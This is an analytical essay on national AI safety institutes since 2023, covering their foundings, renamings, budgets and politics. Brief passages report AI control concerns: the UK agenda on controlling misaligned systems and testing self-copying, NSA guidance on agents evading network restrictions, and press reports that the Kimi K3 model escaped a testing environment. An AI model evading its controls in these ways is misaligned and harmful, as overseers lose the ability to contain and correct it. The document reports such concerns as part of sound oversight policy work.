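# AI safety institutes since 2023: evidence of legitimization or of backlash?

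## How the institutes were founded, and what would count as legitimization or backlash

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, usually without power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the autumn of 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. That November, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), a forum for their technical staff.

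Several of these bodies have since changed their names and turned toward security. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. It remained part of NIST, the federal standards agency, through both changes.

After Bletchley, governments held further summits in Seoul, Paris and India. Observers disagree over whether the series made concern about AI risk respectable or provoked a reaction against it, and both sides cite the institutes as evidence. Several governments now pay people to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), which looks like acceptance. In an apparent backlash, some of the same governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within two years.

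### Testing without the power to forbid

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set up the UK institute, gives the fullest early description of an institute's work. Ministers gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its testers were to examine whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or build a weapon, what harm it might do to society through bias or manipulation, and how well its safeguards withstand attack. They were also to check for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

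The paper also states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Even its access to models depended on companies' goodwill. Leading companies had pledged priority access to the institute's predecessor, and the government committed only to seeking the same for the institute.

Testing was also voluntary in the United States, where a Biden directive made the institute the government's "primary" contact with developers for testing models before and after release, according to Axios's *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). A developer could therefore decline to hand over a model, or release one despite the testers' concerns.

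### The foundings

The British body began with a job broader than safety. In April 2023 the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce that would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. As well as safety, ministers wanted "sovereign" British capability and wide adoption of AI, and they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement. On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling Parliament in the same statement as their plans for the summit.

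The taskforce's work narrowed toward safety while the government was preparing the summit, and when the taskforce became the institute, its other jobs stayed in the technology department. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* held that the body's purpose had "always been the same" under each name, but the April announcement does not support that claim.

The prime minister announced the institute on 26 October, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It launched on 2 November, the last day of the summit. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

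The United States announced its institute the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) presented it as a way to carry out the department's duties under the executive order on AI that President Biden had just signed. The announcement named no budget. Congress later provided "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2024, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Two Democratic and two Republican senators had asked for the money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The institute had no basis in statute, and the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that the department could change or end it.

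Japan came next. It placed its institute inside an existing agency for information technology and assigned it work on evaluation methods and standards, according to the economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024). The institute has less independence than its British counterpart. Ten ministries and five agencies set it up together, and it follows government directives, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025).

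Singapore's government designated an existing university research center as the national institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The center's grant, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, began in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024, according to the government's announcement, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). South Korea's institute opened the same month, before the country's parliament passed the law that provides for it, the AI Basic Act, in December (Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

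| Country | Date | Host body | First budget | Legal basis at the start | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Taskforce April 2023; institute 2 November 2023 | Technology department | £100m, for the taskforce | Ministerial decision | UK government |
| US | November 2023 | NIST | Up to $10m for fiscal 2024 | Departmental decision, in support of an executive order | U.S. Department of Commerce |
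| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No figure in the announcement | Joint decision of ministries and agencies | METI |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | $50m grant, running since 2022 | Official designation | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Industry ministry | C$50m over five years | Government decision | Government of Canada |
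| South Korea | November 2024 | Science ministry responsible | $1.8m a year for four years, for synthetic-content research only | Government decision; statute from 2026 | Stimson Center |

The institutes' funding is hard to compare. Britain's first £100 million was more than ten times the American figure, but it was meant to pay for infrastructure as well as tests, and Singapore's grant also covers privacy and other "trust technologies". Still, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three are technical government bodies concerned with the safety of advanced systems.

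The European Commission created the European Union's AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The office enforces the EU's AI Act, and the Centre for Future Generations, in *The AI Safety Institute Network*, singles out this role as the difference between the office and the national institutes. The office still joined the Network, so we can infer little about a body's powers from its membership.

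### The Network

Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 to a modest commitment, a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", set out in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members. Kenya, which had not signed, became the final founding member after an American announcement in September, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not on the list of members, as Silicon UK pointed out in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

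The Network first met in San Francisco that November, with the US institute as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members described the Network as a forum for building a common technical understanding of AI risks and ways to reduce them. They chose four priorities: research, shared testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each priority is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the statement commits members to little.

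NIST's fact sheet on the San Francisco meeting (2024) describes an earlier joint test, led by American, British and Singaporean experts, of Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B. The experts measured the model's general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its performance in several languages. They did not test for risks involving weapons or loss of control. The exercise was practice in running the same test in different countries, and it showed that small differences in method can change the results.

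### Two hypotheses and what they predict

Legitimization is the process by which governments come to treat a concern as serious enough for lasting staff, money and attention. The most important requirement is that this support lasts, so a launch announcement is not enough, and an institute has to continue after its founders' enthusiasm fades.

Backlash is a reaction against a concern or its advocates that is at least partly caused by their success and reverses or shrinks what they had won. A budget cut alone doesn't establish backlash, since a government might cut every science agency by a tenth, including its safety institute. Showing backlash also requires evidence that the advocates' success helped cause the reaction, such as opponents citing the advocates' influence as their reason, or deeper cuts to the institute than to other science agencies.

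| Indicator | Legitimization predicts | Backlash predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Institutes outlast the leaders who founded them | Governments close them or fold them into other bodies |
| Name | It stays, or changes while the work continues | New leaders drop "safety" and disown what it stood for |
| Mandate | The founding risks stay in scope, loss of control included | Ministers strike out the risks that safety advocates cared about |
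| Money | Funding holds or grows over several years | Cuts go deeper than at comparable bodies |
| Access to models | More developers give earlier and fuller access | Developers withdraw and officials let them |
| Use in decisions | Ministers, regulators or developers act on the findings | Officials bypass the institute |
| Spread | New countries found institutes and members stay in the Network | Foundings stop and members leave |

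Of these indicators, funding and staffing are better evidence of a government's priorities than an institute's name, because the government has to pay for them every year. Names are easy to change, and the UK body had three between April and November 2023. In Canada's launch announcement, the minister called the new body the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", perhaps only because the French *sécurité* means both "safety" and "security".

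Changes to an institute's mandate should be judged against its original scope. The UK institute's founding paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope. In November 2024, still under Biden, the US institute took charge of a taskforce on national security risks, with members from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. Later security work is therefore not in itself a sign of retreat. Removing other work from the mandate would be better evidence, though a government may well remove one part and keep another. Work on bias and work on loss of control have different supporters and opponents, so one concern can gain legitimacy while the other faces backlash.

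Access is also ambiguous because companies have their own motives for giving it. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied to make the US institute permanent, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. A company may prefer one friendly federal tester to many state regulators. The use of an institute's work in decisions comes closest to what legitimization means, but most of these decisions are private.

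### Two rival explanations

Some changes to the institutes may reflect neither legitimization nor backlash. New governments routinely rename and redirect what they inherit, and both founding governments lost office soon afterward, the British in July 2024 and the American in January 2025. If turnover explains the changes, they should cluster after elections, and the previous government's other programs should fare about the same. The American case offers some evidence of this. Axios reported that President Trump ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda, and the directive on the US institute was one of them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), likewise tied the shift of emphasis from safety to security to the change of administration.

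But this explanation can overlap with backlash. Bloomberg Government noted before the handover that Senator Ted Cruz was a vocal critic of Biden's executive order. If a new government campaigned against its predecessor's AI policy, both apply, and only its stated reasons can help to tell them apart.

The other rival explanation is that the institutes changed because the models did. As AI systems became more useful to hackers, a government of any party might have moved its testers toward cybersecurity. In that case, changes should follow the release of new models more closely than they follow elections, and they should be similar in countries with quite different politics. A possible example is the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. Legis1, summarizing a Congressional Research Service report, describes it as treating advanced AI as both a strategic asset and a possible means of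 attack. Growth in an institute's budget after such an order would also fit legitimization, but the cause might be the technology rather than anyone's advocacy.

### How much the institutes can reveal about the summits

Even a clear conclusion about the institutes would only partly settle the argument about the summits. The British taskforce was funded six months before the Bletchley summit. In her foreword to the founding paper, Donelan traced the urgency to the release of ChatGPT, "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The same prime minister championed both the institute and the summit, so neither may have caused the other.

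Officials gave two origins for the US institute. NIST (2023) said the institute was announced at the summit, and in the same release called it part of NIST's response to Biden's executive order. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) describes the institute as "born from international discussions". When Senator Schumer announced the institute's first budget, he presented the institute as support for Biden's order.

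British ministers presented Britain as the leader. "Numerous countries followed suit", Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at Seoul, in the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. That release counted Singapore among the followers a day before Singapore designated its institute, and the Americans had been only about a week behind Britain. Observers with less stake in the claim give it some support. Whittaker, in *AI Safety Institutes*, a summary of the study by Araujo and colleagues, reports that the process leading up to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced the British, American and Japanese bodies. But that process involved more than the summit itself, and Japan had other prompts. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* mentioned the Japanese plan alongside the G7's talks on AI, which Japan had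 led.

The link is stronger for later developments. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the Australian government published, leaders backed efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes. The Network grew directly out of that summit, which South Korea co-hosted. Canada cited both the Bletchley Declaration and the Network when it launched its institute.

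This complicates both camps' arguments, because the British and American institutes, which they cite most, have the clearest origins outside the summits. If the US government turned against its institute, it may have been reacting to Biden's order. ChatGPT and its successors may be enough to explain why the British government would keep its own. The fate of the Canadian and South Korean institutes, and of the Network, is more direct evidence of the summits' effects.

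## Official documents: new names and new mandates, 2025-26

Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, governments renamed the UK institute once, the Network once and the US institute twice. The first three changes each removed the word "safety". The fourth was the second renaming of the US institute, whose name no longer contained the word.

An official text accompanied or followed each change, so readers can check what the government dropped, kept and added. These texts are good evidence of the reasons a government wanted to give, and those reasons help to identify backlash. They are weaker evidence of what the staff did afterward.

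### Britain, February 2025

The British change came days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also objected to foreign governments' rules for American technology companies and said the United States would keep its AI free of ideological bias and censorship. The administration had left its own institute out of the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, recounts. A British spokesperson complained that the declaration did too little on national security.

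On 14 February, three days after the summit closed, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle belonged to the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's.

In engineering, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and other unintended harm, and "security" means protection from deliberate attack. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on translating the two terms into Chinese, which has a single root (*anquan*) for both, uses the British renaming to show that they are not near-synonyms in English. Taken literally, the new name would exclude harm that an AI system does with no attacker behind it, but Kyle did not take it that literally.

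On the day of the speech, Kyle's department published the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee (Kyle (2025)), and a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), followed ten days later. All three list the same dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They also announce a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and closer work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

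The clearest loss was work on bias, which had been in the UK government's founding paper. The institute would now "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge AI systems. That is a fair description of the institute, though Kyle told Onwurah that the department was dealing with bias and freedom of speech through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That scheme supports new ways of reducing bias, but it probably cannot replace a team of testers with access to unreleased models.

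Ministers were not fully candid about this loss. Kyle said in the written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the focus had been on security from the start. That was fair for weapons and cybercrime but not for bias. The press release is inconsistent, because the change is described as a "reset" but Kyle promises that the institute's work "won't change".

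More surprisingly, the letter and the written statement both address the risk of AI systems escaping their operators' control. They cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the warning that risks may come "from the models themselves". In the statement, Kyle added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". The press release gives examples only of people misusing AI, so anyone who read it alone could reasonably conclude that the government had lost interest in loss of control. Governments had commissioned Bengio's report at the Bletchley summit, so a minister from a different party was relying on the summits' own work to justify what the institute did, even as he took "safety" out of its name.

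The institute's later research plans support this. The AI Security Institute lists six areas of risk, including autonomous systems that act harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Another list includes alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend), methods for controlling somewhat misaligned systems, and tests of whether a model can copy itself or evade control. The agenda still includes manipulation of people's views, but neither list mentions bias.

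The group the institute was meant to protect also narrowed. The old AI Safety Institute said its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In the press release, Kyle spoke of protecting "our citizens – and those of our allies". His wording is ordinary for a security conference, and the change may mean little.

Kyle's letter gives two reasons for the change. The letter says that the new name matched what the public would expect of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over 18 months. The second reason is what we would expect if the institutes changed because AI models became more capable. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". None of the three texts criticizes the previous government or the people who had campaigned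 for the institute. The disclaimer about free speech may have been meant partly for Washington, given what Vance had said in Paris that week, but Kyle did not say so.

### The United States, June 2025

The US institute had set out its aims a year earlier, in May 2024. The American standards body ANSI's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), described an institute concerned with the whole "spectrum of risks, including those to national security, public safety, and individual rights". NIST said the strategy rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

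The Trump administration at first planned to keep "safety" in the US AI Safety Institute's new name. Days before the change, two people familiar with the plans told Axios that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. But on 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials did not explain why they had dropped "safety".

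The announcement, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was much more hostile to the past than anything Kyle had published. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The text uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name and does not mention public safety or individual rights.

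Lutnick's complaint makes more sense as an attack on President Biden's AI policy in general than as a description of the institute, which could not regulate anyone. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National (2026), had promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" on AI, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas".

This is the strongest evidence of backlash in any of the renamings, because a new government gave its opponents' policy as the reason for the change. But Lutnick's complaints about censorship and left-wing ideas concerned rules on bias and misinformation. He did not dispute that AI might help someone build a weapon, or that people might lose control of it. The people who had pressed governments to take those dangers seriously were at most a secondary target.

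The list of six duties that followed kept much of the old institute's role. The institute would still be industry's main point of contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and work with the defense, energy and homeland security departments. Its tests for national security risks were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The word "demonstrable" could be meant to exclude loss of control, which many people still considered speculative in mid-2025. The list does not name that risk, and it mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with systems built by America's adversaries. But "such as" leaves the list open, and a speculative risk may later become demonstrable.

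The center's duties concerning foreign rivals were new or much more prominent. It was to compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign AI and look for hidden backdoors in it. Its international role changed most. As the institute, it had chaired the Network's first meeting, but it was now to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards. In Paris, Vance had made the same objection to foreign rules.

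In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group launched with about 200 industry partners, as the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The agency openly described a change of purpose as well as name. According to The National, NIST said that the group's goals had widened to include innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out President Trump's AI action plan. The consortium would "continue some of its previous work".

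### The Network, December 2025

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology department (DSIT), attributed the new name to "evolving priorities" and the speed of AI's development. Britain became the Network's coordinator, and the release does not explain why the lead passed from the United States.

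The British release lists the same ten members as at the Network's founding, including the United States. The subject matter is also largely the same, since shared testing methods were among the Network's original priorities. But the stated purpose of the testing has changed. In 2024 it was to understand and reduce AI's risks. The release describes shared ways of measuring the "capabilities of advanced AI", presents public trust as a means to wider adoption, and does not use the word "risk". This is only modest evidence, because a press release is less detailed than a mission statement, but it suggests the Network is moving away from safety as its public reason for existing.

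Another, more mundane explanation is that the old name no longer described the network's members very well. By then neither the British nor the American member called itself a safety institute, and the EU's member, the AI Office, never had.

### The United States again, autumn 2026

The second American renaming had nothing to do with safety. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) traced the idea to his speech at the United Nations a week earlier, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

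Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies to websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not statutes. The order does not change the legal definition, so "super intelligence" covers exactly the systems that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Agencies have followed the order unevenly. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments in December.

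NIST complied quickly. It last edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. By 20 October the AI safety institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the duties of June 2025 almost word for word. It replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout and changes two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to "NIST staff". It keeps the "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples.

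The US government had told its existing center to use a different word for the same technology. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human abilities, the kind of system that people worried about loss of control fear most, so someone who knew only the center's name might think the government had created it to deal with that danger.

The center did take up a form of loss of control that month, though not because of its name. It published guidance with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions its user did not intend. Examples in NSA (2026) include an agent getting around network restrictions or exploiting a flaw to enter a system without authorization. The list of duties includes no such risk. This suggests that Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" were never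 a firm limit, and that the center could work on a danger once agencies considered it a practical problem.

### The dispute over the names

| Renaming | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, February 2025 | "Safety"; work on bias | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Criminal misuse team; explicit order to test models from any country |
| US institute, June 2025 | "Safety"; public safety and individual rights as named concerns | Voluntary testing; national security risks; place inside NIST | Duties on foreign rivals and foreign regulation |
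| Network, December 2025 | "Safety"; risk as the stated reason for testing | All ten members; shared testing methods | British coordinator |
| US institute, autumn 2026 | "Artificial intelligence" | All six duties | "Super intelligence" |

Some observers see the new names as a retreat. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the first American change, called it a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's statement supports much of this. Individual rights disappeared from the mandate, competition with other countries became a duty, and the announcement's title described the new center as "pro-innovation". But the contrast is too sharp if it implies that the center stopped looking for serious dangers, because biological and chemical weapons stayed on its list.

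*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behavior, extends the argument to Britain and to the summits, whose titles went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It accepts that each change had its own cause, but describes a common shift away from treating checks for catastrophic risk before release as the "dominant public frame". This seems right about public framing but would be wrong about mandates, since both institutes kept weapons in scope and the British one also kept loss of control.

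The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of the AI industry. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, took the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would approve such systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The British texts confirm the partnership but not this purpose. They describe the laboratory's role as helping to assess the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and they do not give the institute the job of approving systems for military use. The concern about industry has more support, because the same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the institute tests. A different unit in the department negotiated the agreement,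 but that unit and the institute both answered to Kyle.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, took the most optimistic view. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Similarly, the Information Technology Industry Council praised the continued emphasis on voluntary testing, CIO Dive reported. Both groups wanted Congress to fund the center, which gave them a reason to stress continuity. Carson's description is accurate if the core mission was testing models for threats to national security, but not if it included the 2024 institute's broader concern for individual rights.

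The texts therefore fit Carson's reading best on testing and Carvao's best on purpose. They also suggest that "safety" had referred to at least two sets of concerns. In their documents, both countries dropped bias and individual rights but kept concern about weapons. Concern about loss of control remained in Britain's formal mandate and returned in American guidance.

Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea did not follow the British and American example and still had "safety" in their institutes' names at the end of 2025. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute that November, shortly before the Network dropped the word. These choices suggest that the Paris summit did not make "safety" an embarrassment everywhere.

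Keeping or dropping the word "safety" proves little, because neither a name nor a list of duties shows whether an institute has enough staff to run its tests or whether developers will give it access to their models.

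## Resources and politics: money, staff, leadership and law

In mid-2026 the US institute had about $15 million a year. Its British counterpart had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article on the AI policy news site Transformer. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, published by CNN in August, that the US institute had roughly 30 staff.

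Two-thirds of the American money is regular funding. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. Congress's first contribution, for fiscal 2024, was also up to $10 million, so the regular budget has not grown. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year.

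This gap is poor evidence of backlash, because the US institute was already small under Biden and stayed small under Trump.

### The US institute loses ground

The US institute probably came closest to collapse in early 2025, when the new administration planned to dismiss probationary employees across NIST. These were mostly recent hires, and the institute had many of them because it was barely a year old. It narrowly escaped the cuts, which would have been weak evidence about attitudes to AI safety, since the administration was dismissing recent hires throughout the government, whatever they worked on.

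A year later the institute's priorities looked quite commercial. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad to favor American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, though they might come under secure deployment.

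In April Anthropic said its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it was too dangerous to release publicly. The government had no settled way to handle such a model, and over the following months several agencies competed for the job.

The institute changed leaders twice that month. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in charge for four days when the White House removed him. Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

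On 5 May the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for joint research and for testing models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could now expect early access to models from the leading American developers.

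A few days later the institute deleted the announcement from its website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. There is no sign that the agreements ended, and NIST still lists making voluntary agreements among the institute's duties.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary program for reviewing frontier models before release. It also told the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The same agencies would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter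 from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

The institute's duties had covered only "unclassified evaluations" since June 2025, so the order did not formally take work away from it. But cybersecurity was the first of the three risks Lutnick had told it to focus on, and other agencies would now set the government's main benchmark for that risk.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the administration had also ordered the institute to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. According to Gold, officials told it to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings between agencies. A wish for secrecy could explain the ban on publishing, but it explains less well why the administration would keep the government's own testers away from other officials.

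Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. In August the administration produced its framework for the voluntary reviews but did not publish it, and Gold found companies unsure what types of models the program would cover. The institute still had a role in the framework in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

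### How far the publication halt reached

NIST lists at least five items from the institute that appeared after the June order, so ABC News's November report that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong.

| Published after the halt | Subject |
|---|---|
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A model from the Chinese company Z.ai, released on 16 June |
| Joint preliminary assessment with the UK institute, July | The hacking abilities of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot |
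| Notice on GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's next model, released on 14 August |
| Key practices for incident readiness and response | Incidents while developers train and test models |
| Draft practices for evaluating "uplift", open for comment until 22 February 2027 | How to measure what a model adds to a person's abilities |

All three models in the table are Chinese. The administration seems to have allowed reports on foreign models and on methods, while keeping findings about American models private. It is hard to tell how much the public lost, because the institute had published little about individual American models since its Biden-era joint tests with Britain.

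The institute's reports on Chinese models may have become less complete. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, relied on press accounts to complain that the reports no longer covered censorship and propaganda. If those accounts were right, the institute had stopped publishing findings that Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to publish where appropriate.

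### Who leads the US institute now

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the institute's acting director since Fall left. Raman was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the institute still had none.

The White House has been taking more direct control of the institute. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Former officials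 who spoke to the Associated Press described the new reporting arrangement as informal.

Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). None is from the Commerce Department. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group. In late November, DiMolfetta reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026) that Clayton would also temporarily run the cyber office, one of the two offices to which the institute's officials were due to report.

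Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view is plausible, given how little influence the institute had over the summer. But its findings will be less useful to outsiders who suspect that political staff have edited them.

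### Defenders in Congress

Politicians from both parties objected to the treatment of the institute. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June, asking them to let the institute keep working and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He welcomed the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency and the institute to work together. He argued that published findings help American researchers and deter businesses from using unsafe Chinese models.

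Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the White House had "ousted" both Burns and Fall, although the Commerce Department maintained that Fall had resigned. Khanna also asked why the institute had removed the agreements from its website and stopped publishing reports, and how the department would manage risks from Chinese models without a permanent director.

Both letters are based largely on concern about competition with China. Khanna's is closer to the concerns of the institutes' founders, because he cited reports that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. The letters do support the institute, but some of that support might not extend to testing American models for the same behavior.

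The institute's supporters have been trying to write its existence and duties into statute since 2024. That year, committees approved bills to do so, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House, but neither became law.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the main attempt in 2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House science committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would codify the institute, authorize $20 million for it and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers wanted more, but House rules capped the amount at $20 million. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

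Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million, which is more than the British institute's apparent annual budget. One section would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it oversee licensed organizations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The draft would override some state AI laws, and most Democrats consider that provision too broad. Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the bill by July.

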